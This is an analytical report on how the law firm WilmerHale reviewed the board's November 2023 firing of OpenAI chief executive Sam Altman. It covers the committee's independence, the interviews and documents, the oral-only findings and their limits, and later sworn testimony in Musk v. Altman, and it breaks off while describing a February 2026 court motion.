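# How WilmerHale conducted its review of Sam Altman's November 2023 firing

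## Why did OpenAI order an outside review, and who controlled it?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 21 November it agreed to take him back. In December two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm finished in March 2024, and the board then declared its full confidence in Altman.

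Altman was already running OpenAI again when WilmerHale started its review. The review could therefore support or undermine his return, but it could not inform the decision to bring him back.

### The firing and the return

OpenAI's board had unusual power over its chief executive. The founders set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board continued to govern the whole organization. Most of the directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity, according to OpenAI's (2023) announcement of the firing. Investors usually lead a start-up's board, the Press Herald noted that week. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had put in $13 billion but had neither a board seat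 nor a vote.

OpenAI's board had six members that November, a group the company later called the Prior Board. Four of them removed the other two, Altman and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chair. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Court exhibits examined by the technology news site GeekWire show that they gave little warning. They told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and their choice as interim chief executive, the night before. She called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman.

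The board gave only one reason in its November 17 statement announcing the firing. After "a deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered the directors in doing their job and that they no longer had confidence in him as a leader. The accusation was serious, but the board gave employees and investors no examples. Nadella testified in 2026 that he, too, never got a specific explanation beyond "not consistently candid", according to GeekWire's report from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft.

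The board's decision held for four days. Brockman quit within hours. Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him and Altman. Sutskever had changed his mind. Murati had pushed to rehire the pair in different roles, and the board replaced her with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nadella later confirmed in sworn pretrial testimony that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at about $25 billion.

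Shear promised to look into the firing when he took over, PBS reported, before there was any deal for Altman's return. Once the deal was done, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that the independent investigation announced earlier that week would continue. The same person said the directors had slowly lost trust in Altman, but did not point to any serious wrongdoing. Wodecki (2023), in *Sam Altman Returns as OpenAI CEO*, cited a report from the news site The Verge that Altman had agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct in return for his job. On these accounts, the review was part of a settlement in which the Prior Board gave up the firing and Altman accepted an investigation of it.

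Under the settlement, Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, became chair, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, joined the board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed. OpenAI made these changes official on 29 November in a blog post by Altman, which Metz (2023) reported the same day in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. WilmerHale was hired nine days later.

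### How a law firm's internal investigation works

A company that wants to find out what went wrong inside it will often hire an outside law firm to investigate. Legally, the firm is working for a client, even though its review can look like a public inquiry. The client may be the company as a whole, but when senior managers or directors are under scrutiny, it is usually a committee of directors who took no part in the events. The client and the firm agree on what the lawyers will examine, and the client can widen or narrow the scope later. The client also receives the results and decides who else sees them. The lawyers cannot compel testimony. Employees generally talk to them because their employer asks them to, but a director who has left can decline.

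Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers from disclosure to an opponent, normally covers a law firm's internal investigation. Together with related protections for lawyers' working papers, it tends to cover interview notes, analysis and advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an opponent in a lawsuit can still question a witness under oath about what she did or saw, even if the lawyers' record of their interview with her is protected. The privilege belongs to the client, who can give it up, for instance by publishing what the lawyers wrote.

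In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said that boards like to use law firms because privilege protects the problems that turn up. He said the usual aims are to find compliance failures and head off complaints that the directors failed to act, and that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest. An internal investigation is therefore not designed to produce a public account of the truth, though the client can choose to release one.

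WilmerHale's client was a Special Committee of OpenAI's board, made up of Taylor and Summers. When OpenAI announced the results in March 2024, it said the committee had given WilmerHale the resources and authority needed for a comprehensive review. It also said the firm had looked at management and governance issues already raised with the Prior Board, and at others the lawyers identified themselves. If that is right, the committee did not hold the lawyers to a fixed list of questions, which counts in its favour. But this is the client's description of its own instructions. The announcement does not include the terms of the engagement, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the committee put anything off limits.

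### The choice of WilmerHale

Altman and Taylor made the first formal commitment to a review in their messages to staff when Altman officially returned. Taylor promised "an independent committee of the Board to oversee a review of the recent events". He listed this among steps to "further stabilize" the organisation, alongside separate promises to recruit directors and improve governance. Altman wrote that all three directors, including D'Angelo, would oversee the review.

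By 8 December D'Angelo was no longer listed as a committee member, and Taylor's update that day named only himself and Summers. OpenAI gave no public explanation, but the obvious one is that D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman and could hardly supervise an inquiry into his own decision. Without him, the committee lacked the only remaining director who knew at first hand why the Prior Board had acted. Taylor and Summers also held two of the three seats on the board that would receive their recommendation, so the board was very likely to adopt it.

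Taylor said the committee had interviewed several leading law firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin, senior partners in WilmerHale's New York office. Sahni had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan and was about to become the firm's managing partner. His clients that year included Caroline Ellison, Sam Bankman-Fried's deputy, who cooperated with prosecutors in the fraud case over the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. WilmerHale regularly conducted outside reviews like this one. In 2021 the video game maker Activision Blizzard hired it to investigate the company's culture after accusations of sexual harassment.

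Three days before OpenAI announced WilmerHale's appointment, the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania gave narrow, legalistic answers at a congressional hearing about antisemitism on campus. WilmerHale had coached both of them, and Penn's president resigned within days. Bloomberg Law treated the OpenAI job as the firm's chance to move past the episode.

Outside lawyers disagreed about what the review was for. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought it would help the new board make credible decisions. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said it felt "more like a showpiece", meant to restore the confidence of investors and of employees who had found the firing disruptive. Both made these predictions in December 2023, without inside knowledge of the review. Still, Gaugush was right to count employees among the review's audience. Nearly the whole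 staff had just threatened to leave over Altman's removal, and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis that the new directors had joined the board to end.

Observers also wondered whether WilmerHale would write a report. Park warned that secrecy "could send a negative message", particularly while regulators were looking at OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. The firm briefed the committee on its findings, and OpenAI published a short summary.

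### How independent was the committee?

Taylor and Summers had not sat on the Prior Board, so they were not reviewing their own conduct. The dispute is about their relationship with Altman. Journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the departing directors insisted on an inquiry as a condition of leaving, that Altman at first resisted it, and that he was closely consulted on the choice of Taylor and Summers.

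Exhibits from Musk's lawsuit bear directly on the last of these claims. On 21 November 2023 Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about who should sit on the new board, and asked whether particular candidates would be acceptable. Scott answered one name with "Strong strong no". The version of the thread released at trial showed that he meant Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Altman then proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive. GeekWire reported that, under this proposal, Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing.

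Altman proposed the people who would oversee the inquiry into his own conduct, after first trying their names out on OpenAI's largest investor. He was much more involved than most readers would expect from the phrase "independent committee". Fortune (2023) said at the time that Altman had "secured a more favorable board".

The same messages also contain evidence on the other side. Smith objected to Summers as unpredictable and too risky, evidently believing that he might turn against Altman. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote. Altman replied that he would accept it, "given my conversations with him" and given where things stood, and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He seems to have been accepting terms he disliked, and the board still had to agree to them. The messages don't show what Altman and Summers had said to each other in those earlier conversations, which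 is an important gap. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Musk's lawyers, who chose which documents to file, argue that the thread shows how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it held no seat.

Taylor had also publicly committed himself to Altman's return before the review began. In a message to staff on 29 November, he wrote on behalf of the board that "we are thrilled" to have Altman, Murati and Brockman back leading the company, and he promised the review in the same message. Altman's own message that day thanked Taylor and Summers by name, saying that they had "put their lives on hold" and done "an incredible amount to support the mission". A chair would be expected to welcome back a chief executive warmly after a week of chaos, so Taylor's remark does not prove that he had made up his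 mind about the facts. But the review was later used to support the outcome he had welcomed. In March 2024 the committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision of 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman.

OpenAI says the committee was independent and gave the lawyers what they needed. At a deposition on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's counsel asked Sutskever whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. He answered "No," and then, "Nothing to my knowledge." His answer gives OpenAI's position some support. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman and had accused him in writing of "a consistent pattern of lying", so he had no obvious wish to speak well of the process that cleared the way for Altman to stay.

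However, his answer carries less weight than it first seems to. He testified that he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his legal fees. He remembered that the investigators had interviewed him but could not recall their firm's name. When counsel then asked whether he had reason to question the investigation's integrity, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" and agreed that he could not judge it either way.

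## What did WilmerHale do between December 2023 and March 2024?

WilmerHale worked on the review for 91 days. OpenAI wrote in its published summary that the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, evaluated "various corporate actions" and briefed the Special Committee several times. This short account by the firm's client is still the main source on how the firm worked. Journalists, and lawyers questioning witnesses in Musk's case, have since added some detail, most importantly that WilmerHale delivered its findings orally, without a written report.

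### From the hiring to the announcement

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported that Taylor promised "an effective and timely review" when he announced the appointment on 8 December. The people involved then said almost nothing in public. When Bloomberg Law asked about the review twelve days in, WilmerHale declined to comment and Taylor's spokeswoman had nothing to offer "at this point". The two lead partners, Sahni and Levin, belonged to a large investigations group that also included Preet Bharara, once the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, and Stephanie Avakian, a former enforcement director at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI's summary does not include the number of lawyers who took part.

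The SEC was also investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors, and sent the company a subpoena in December, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. SEC officials were examining Altman's internal communications and seeking records from current and former OpenAI officials and directors. WilmerHale was therefore probably reviewing some of the same material as the SEC, which, unlike the law firm, could compel people to hand it over.

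The Journal's story came out in late February 2024, near the end of the review. GZERO Media's *OpenAI’s Altman incident under investigation* reported that WilmerHale would soon present its findings to the board. In early March, a New York Times article about Murati's role in the events before the firing also reported that the inquiry was almost over. Murati had written Altman a memo about his conduct and taken her concerns to the board.

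OpenAI announced the results on 8 March. Altman regained his board seat the same day, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart.

### The interviews

OpenAI put the witnesses into four groups: members of the Prior Board, OpenAI executives, advisers to the Prior Board, and "other pertinent witnesses". It gave no names or exact number. "Dozens" of interviews could mean 24, which is roughly two a week, or three or four times as many. The number of people interviewed may be smaller, because lawyers often go back to an important witness after reading more documents.

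A reader can identify some of the people interviewed. Sutskever said in his deposition that the investigators had interviewed him, and he fits two of the groups because he was both a director and an executive. OpenAI's counsel asked him only one question about the interview, so his testimony doesn't include its date, length or subject. He felt unable to judge the investigation's integrity, which is unsurprising because a witness doesn't see how the lawyers weigh his interview against the others.

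D'Angelo very probably spoke to the lawyers as well. OpenAI wrote that current and former directors had cooperated, and he was the only director still serving in early 2024 who had been on the board when it fired Altman. The former directors who cooperated could be any of the other five from that board. The summary doesn't identify Toner or McCauley as witnesses. It doesn't mention Murati either, although Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her.

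The summary also leaves out whether WilmerHale interviewed Altman, who could belong to either group because he was an executive and had sat on the Prior Board. WilmerHale very likely did interview him, since a review of this kind would be hard to complete without his account. The firm also faulted the Prior Board for giving him no opportunity to address its concerns, and its lawyers are unlikely to have repeated that omission. It is harder to know how they tested what he told them, which matters a good deal because he had been accused of not being candid.

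The Prior Board's advisers presumably included lawyers, and the new directors could let WilmerHale hear those lawyers' privileged advice. The "other pertinent witnesses" might be former employees, investors or Microsoft executives. OpenAI also wrote that "many" employees had cooperated, which does not show how many people WilmerHale approached or whether anyone refused.

A claim circulated online in March 2024 that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality. The commentator who made it was repeating what someone had told him, and neither the published summary nor Sutskever's account of his interview confirms it. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline along with the results, but mentioned no such channel in its description of the review. This is the closest thing to support for the claim, but it is weak evidence because so short a summary could easily have left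 out an anonymous channel.

The claim is still plausible, since it would describe ordinary practice. American lawyers who interview a company's employees normally begin with an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. They explain that they represent the company and not the employee, that the privilege over the conversation belongs to the company, and that the company may decide to disclose what the employee tells them. The warning would have mattered more than usual at OpenAI, because Altman, who was under review, was chief executive again and the lawyers were reporting to directors he had proposed. An employee with a complaint about him had good reason to be careful, even if the lawyers meant to treat the complaint fairly.

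### The documents and the "corporate actions"

OpenAI's figure of 30,000 documents averages about 330 a day over 91 days, which indicates little about how carefully anyone read them. At one minute per document, five people could finish in two and a half weeks (500 hours in total), while ten minutes per document would occupy about ten people full time for all thirteen weeks. In a typical document review, the lawyers copy the email, chat messages and files of the people involved, then narrow the collection by date and search term and remove duplicates. Reviewers sort what remains for relevance, usually fast, and pass a much smaller set to the senior lawyers, who use it to question witnesses.

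A document is not a fixed unit, either. A one-line message counts as one, and so does the 52-page Sutskever memo.

The summary leaves out more useful information: whose accounts the lawyers copied, how far back they went, which terms they searched for, and how much they collected before filtering. This matters because some of the evidence behind the firing was outside ordinary company email. Sutskever testified that he sent his memo using a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. The memo includes a screenshot of text messages between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, and at the 2025 deposition Musk's lawyers complained that they still had no copy of it.

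An investigator who searched only the company's servers could have missed all of this. But WilmerHale could have asked Sutskever and the other directors for what they had, and they may well have handed it over. The summary doesn't show which happened.

"Various corporate actions" is the vaguest item on OpenAI's list. A corporate action is normally a formal step by a company or its board, such as a vote, an appointment or a contract. The removal of Altman and Brockman qualifies, but the phrase could also cover almost any other decision by the Prior Board or Altman. Bloomberg Law had written in December that a key question was whether WilmerHale would also scrutinize OpenAI's corporate structure. On 8 March the board adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a committee on mission and strategy, but OpenAI did not credit any of these changes to WilmerHale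 in its announcement.

### How the committee received the findings

WilmerHale briefed the Special Committee on the review's progress as well as its conclusions, so Taylor and Summers heard how the inquiry was going before it ended. This is normal, since a client may need to widen the scope or help the lawyers reach a witness, but it also gave the committee chances to steer the review. OpenAI published no dates or minutes of the briefings, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee did so.

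OpenAI's announcement did not mention a written report. In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, for which they had spoken to more than 100 people. Farrow discussed it the following week in The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. He said they had confirmed that WilmerHale kept its findings to oral briefings, and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. About half of the release concerns the review, and the rest deals mainly with the new directors and the governance changes.

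The Special Committee released the summary of WilmerHale's review, though early coverage could give the impression that the firm had published it. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) attributed the conclusions to WilmerHale "in a summary made public today". The public has no text from the law firm, so it cannot compare the lawyers' conclusions with what their client published.

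Accounts also differ on who received the oral briefing on the findings. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received it, and Altman replied that he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told the journalists that this was a lie. Farrow thinks the statement appears to be untrue, though he allowed that Altman may have been misinformed. He added that some board members were already saying the briefing should have happened.

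A written report would have made this much easier to settle, because the company could have shown which directors received a copy. If Altman's critics are right, the directors who joined in or after March 2024 have had to rely on what Taylor and Summers told them about the evidence.

### Why a client might not want a report

There are sound reasons to ask lawyers for oral findings. A written report can leak, and a regulator or an opponent in a lawsuit can demand it. Privilege offers some protection, but a court may decide that it doesn't apply. OpenAI had more cause than most companies to worry about this, because it had already received the SEC's subpoena, and Musk filed his first lawsuit against it at the end of February, about a week before the announcement. Writing a report also takes time, and Altman's position was formally unsettled until the review ended.

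In the review's defense, WilmerHale's job was to inform two directors who had a decision to make, and lawyers can investigate carefully even if they present their results orally.

An oral briefing is hard for others to check later, because no text ties each finding to its evidence and the people who were in the room may come to remember it differently. It also leaves shareholders with fewer records to examine. Farrow said shareholders might use section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which lets them demand a company's internal records, against OpenAI if the company went public. But they can only obtain records that exist, and privilege would normally keep the lawyers' interview notes from them.

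Farrow contrasted the OpenAI review with investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two American companies that collapsed in the early 2000s after accounting frauds. He said WilmerHale investigated both and that the work produced hundreds of published pages. Many of the legal experts he interviewed, he said, found it extraordinary that the firm had kept the OpenAI findings out of writing.

The comparison is good evidence that a law firm can produce a long public report when circumstances call for one, but weaker evidence that OpenAI departed from normal practice. Enron and WorldCom were publicly traded, and their frauds had cost outside investors billions of dollars. By the time the reports came out, the companies had little left to protect through secrecy. OpenAI was a private company with a thriving business, whose chief executive was accused of not being candid with its directors. Most companies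 in that position would keep the results to themselves, as de Bretteville had indicated in December.

Some operating companies do publish such reports, though. Bloomberg Law cited Starbucks, where the law firm Covington & Burling published a civil rights audit after the company was accused of racial bias. That audit differed from an inquiry into one executive's honesty, but Starbucks, like OpenAI, had a reputation and a business to protect.

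OpenAI's nonprofit mission strengthens the case for a fuller account, because most of the people OpenAI was meant to serve had no access to its directors. An ordinary private company answers mainly to its owners, who can question the directors privately.

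## Which questions did the review answer, and which did it leave open?

OpenAI's published findings explain why and how the Prior Board fired Altman. They don't settle whether he had misled the directors, which was the accusation behind the firing.

### The scope of the review

In OpenAI's (2023) update of 8 December, Taylor described WilmerHale's job only as "the review of recent events". The published summary is more specific about the task, which was to review "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. On its face, that is an inquiry into one decision by four directors, not into Altman's record as chief executive.

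Critics complained as soon as the summary came out that a review of the firing alone would miss Altman's outside business projects and the promises they accused him of breaking. In 2026, the blogger thezvi made a harsher criticism in *OpenAI #16*, arguing from Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article that Taylor and Summers had limited the inquiry to possible crimes and were looking for a way to "acquit" Altman.

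Both complaints conflict with OpenAI's statement that WilmerHale also evaluated wider management and governance issues, including those already raised with the Prior Board. If that statement is accurate, the lawyers looked at the Sutskever memo and Murati's concerns, which went well beyond possible crimes.

But "evaluated" could cover anything from reading the memo to testing each allegation against documents and witnesses, and OpenAI published no conclusion on any individual complaint. The lawyers could also have examined a wide range of conduct and then applied a standard that only something close to a crime would meet. The charge that the review was narrow is therefore more convincing when applied to what OpenAI published than to what WilmerHale examined.

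### Why the Prior Board acted

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the Prior Board and Altman "precipitated the events of November 17". This identifies the cause of the firing but not who was at fault, because directors can stop trusting a chief executive when he lies to them or when they become suspicious without good reason. Gerut noted the same day that the company had not explained where the loss of trust came from or how it led to Altman's dismissal.

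The firm also concluded that the November 17 statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The rationale in that statement was that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. After months of speculation about a hidden reason, the finding establishes that this was the directors' real one.

A finding that the board gave its real reason for firing Altman does not establish that the reason was true. Suppose a shop owner writes to a cashier that he is dismissing her because he believes she stole from the till. An investigator can confirm that the letter gives his real reason without checking whether any money is missing.

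WilmerHale then ruled out some other motives. It found that worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products had not prompted the firing, and neither had the company's finances, the speed at which it was developing its technology, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. These findings concern the directors' motives and don't show that OpenAI's products were safe or that it had told investors the truth, which the SEC was still examining. Gerut went too far in writing that the review "lays to rest speculation that Altman was up to something nefarious".

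The groups on that list are all outsiders. The Prior Board's complaint was about what Altman had told the board itself, so the list does not clear him of it.

WilmerHale's mandate included Brockman's removal from the board, but the summary contains no finding on why he was removed or how he had behaved. OpenAI also gave no reason in its November 17 statement, when it announced that he would step down as chairman "as a part of this transition" and keep his job.

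### How the Prior Board acted

WilmerHale criticized the directors mostly for their procedure. It found that they acted on "an abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no advance notice, and decided without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

This can be reconciled with the board's November 17 statement, which described "a deliberative review process". WilmerHale vouched for the statement's account of the decision and the reasons for it, but not explicitly for its description of the process. Directors can also discuss something at length without investigating it.

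Toner later gave roughly this account in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). In October 2023, she said, two executives began telling the directors that they couldn't trust Altman. They described a toxic atmosphere, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots and other documentation. The directors discussed this intensively for several weeks. They told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine the board if he learned what they were considering.

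Toner acknowledged the secrecy and defended it. Her explanation accounts fairly well for why the board gave no notice and held no hearing. It is less persuasive about why the board didn't conduct a full inquiry, since it could perhaps have asked outside lawyers to quietly check the documents it already held.

A poor process makes the directors' conclusion less reliable, but not necessarily wrong. WilmerHale was well placed to conduct the inquiry the Prior Board had skipped, but if it did, OpenAI did not publish the result.

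WilmerHale also found that the directors believed the firing would "mitigate internal management challenges" and did not expect it to destabilize the company. This finding clears them of knowingly putting OpenAI at risk, though they misjudged the effect of the firing. The finding does not show how serious the management challenges were or whether Altman had caused them.

### What Taylor added on the press call

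Taylor's remarks to reporters on 8 March 2024 were more favourable to the board that fired Altman than the written summary was. O'Brien and Hadero quoted him in *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* as saying the review had concluded "that the board acted in good faith". Those words do not appear in the summary.

In corporate law, directors act in good faith when they honestly try to serve the organization and have no improper purpose, even if they act on a mistaken belief. According to the written findings, the directors gave their real reasons and expected the firing to help, which suggests good faith. But those findings don't expressly rule out a personal grudge or a conflict of interest, and a finding of good faith would come much closer to doing so. Perhaps WilmerHale reached that conclusion in its oral briefing and OpenAI left it out of the summary, or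 perhaps Taylor was paraphrasing the written findings.

He also departed from the text in two smaller ways. He described a breakdown in trust with "Sam and Greg", but the written finding names only Altman. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, he called the problem "simply a breakdown in trust". "Simply" makes it sound like a clash of personalities, which WilmerHale's published findings neither support nor rule out.

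### "Did not mandate removal"

WilmerHale's last finding was that the Prior Board "acted within its broad discretion" when it fired Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's removal was not mandated means only that the board did not have to fire him. The directors were entitled to fire him or keep him, and OpenAI published no finding on whether firing him was a good decision. Some early coverage made stronger claims that don't follow from the text. Good Morning America reported a finding that the removal "wasn't warranted", and Gerut wrote that the review had found the board should not have fired him.

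Both halves set a low bar. A board can generally dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in him, without proving misconduct, so a firing must be quite irregular to fall outside its discretion. Very little that a chief executive does leaves a board with no option except dismissal. OpenAI also did not explain what standard the lawyers used, which might have been the directors' legal duties, the company's policies, or the lawyers' sense of what a reasonable board would tolerate. Under the strictest of these, Altman could have misled the directors several times without making his removal mandatory.

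WilmerHale may have found that Altman misled the board without finding that his conduct mandated removal. Some readers have argued that it must have found no lies, because lying to a board would surely mandate removal. Most lawyers would struggle to excuse a proven lie to directors about something important, but plenty of misleading behavior falls short of that. Toner said Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any single incident, and that the accumulation of incidents over years destroyed the directors' trust. Lawyers who took the incidents one at a time might have found none that required dismissal.

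OpenAI did not say that WilmerHale found Altman had been candid with the board. The company would have had every reason to publish such a finding, and could have done so in one sentence. More likely, the lawyers did not decide the question or reached a mixed answer. This is an inference from OpenAI's silence, though, and a cautious law firm may have avoided ruling on anyone's honesty.

### Whose confidence was it?

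The directors made the decision to back Altman. After receiving the findings, the Special Committee recommended endorsing the rehiring and expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, as did the full board. Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded" that the two were the right leaders for OpenAI.

The summary doesn't attribute to WilmerHale the view that the two men remained the right leaders. News reports can obscure this. O'Brien and Hadero, for instance, put that view directly after the findings, where a reader might take it for one of them. The findings are consistent with the board's confidence in the two men, but they would have been equally consistent with a decision to look for another chief executive.

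If "unanimously" refers to the whole board at the time, it includes D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman four months earlier. His support is some evidence that the review found nothing he thought disqualifying. But he may have concluded that a second upheaval would do more harm than keeping Altman. The announcement doesn't include an explanation from him.

The committee endorsed the rehiring but published no findings about how it happened. The summary covers the Prior Board's decision in some detail but omits the four days that followed, including the staff revolt and Microsoft's part in the negotiations.

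### What remained open

The largest open question is whether Altman misled the Prior Board. Answering it requires establishing what he said in particular incidents, whether it was false or left out something important, and whether he knew. The summary describes no such incidents, so a reader can't tell which allegations WilmerHale confirmed, rejected or left undecided. The same is true of the executives' complaints about how he managed people.

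On the day of the announcement, Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement, quoted by O'Brien and Hadero, that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Both were therefore among the former directors who cooperated with the review. OpenAI's published summary contained no conclusion about deception, even though at least two of the people who fired Altman had raised it with the investigators.

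Altman came closest to admitting a fault that day when he told reporters that he could have handled a dispute with a former board member "with more grace and care", but he didn't concede that he had been dishonest.

### The May 2024 exchange

Toner kept mostly quiet during the investigation, as she had been advised to. In late May 2024, she and McCauley published an article in The Economist, and her interview with The TED AI Show came out two days later.

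In the article, the two former directors stood by the firing, citing the board's duty to provide independent oversight and protect OpenAI's public-interest mission. They thought Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for the company's attempt to govern itself (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). They concluded more broadly that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

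The interview was more specific. Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She gave four examples:

- The board got no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.
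- On multiple occasions he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.
- After Toner co-wrote a research paper that seemed to favor OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

These four claims come from someone who lost a bitter fight with Altman, and she said there were further examples she could not share. But the claims are specific enough to investigate, and none of them appears in the summary, so they help show what the published findings lack.

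In the first of his two replies, which The TED AI Show read at the end of the episode, Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He repeated the review's finding about what had not motivated the firing and added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. He did not address any of Toner's examples. The employees' support was real, but most of them had no way of knowing what Altman had told the directors.

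The second reply, by Taylor and Summers in The Economist, addressed the ChatGPT example. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they pointed out that OpenAI had released the underlying model, GPT-3.5, eight months earlier, and described ChatGPT as a research project whose huge commercial success nobody could have foreseen. These points are a reasonable argument that the lack of notice was less serious than it sounds in hindsight, but they do not contradict the claim that the board was uninformed. Neither The Decoder nor Kachwala reported an answer about the startup fund or the safety processes.

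Taylor and Summers also wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". This is first-hand evidence, but it covers the period after the firing, when Altman had good reason to be careful with the new board because the previous one had just removed him over doubts about his candor.

The reply goes further than the published findings on safety. The Decoder reported Taylor and Summers as saying the review had shown that safety concerns did not necessitate a change of leadership, which is a judgment about whether safety problems were bad enough to require a new chief executive. The published finding is that the decision did not arise out of such concerns, which is a fact about the directors' motives. That finding would still be correct if a board fired someone for dishonesty while overlooking a serious safety problem.

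The summary doesn't show that WilmerHale examined how Altman had handled safety. Taylor and Summers could argue that the finding that his conduct did not mandate removal also covers his conduct on safety, but that is true only if WilmerHale examined it.

Toner's third example makes it harder to separate safety from trust. By her account, the directors distrusted Altman partly because he had misinformed them about safety processes. WilmerHale could treat that as a problem of candor and still report that the firing did not arise out of concerns about product safety. But a board can't oversee safety without reliable information about it. Taylor and Summers had heard the oral briefing and may have known of findings that justified their stronger claim, but the summary they released does not contain any.

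## What have court rulings and sworn testimony since shown about the review?

No court has tested WilmerHale's work. The closest case was Musk v. Altman, in which Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk filed the suit in 2024, and it went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The judge kept nearly all evidence about the review from the jury, but several people involved in the firing testified under oath, and their answers help check some of the published findings.

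### The order to produce documents

Musk's case was about OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the court had to decide whether the firing was relevant to it. In July 2025 Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing. He agreed that the information was "relevant" to Musk's charitable trust and fraud claims (Eslinger, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, 2025). He also granted Musk's request for material on Altman's and Brockman's alleged conflicts of interest (MLex, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*, 2025).

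Neither account of the order mentions WilmerHale's files, which privilege would normally protect. The order gave Musk access to evidence about the firing itself, some of which the investigators had presumably seen.

In October Hixson went further and ordered Sutskever to turn over his memo about Brockman. Musk's lawyers had complained at the deposition that they didn't have it. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) quoted Hixson as finding the memo relevant, though its summary mistakenly named Brockman as the author.

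### The ruling on the WilmerHale evidence

On 24 February 2026 Musk asked the court to keep the review from the jury. He argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary of the conclusions while limiting how far his side could examine the review's scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). He also thought jurors might defer to a prominent law firm instead of weighing the facts themselves.

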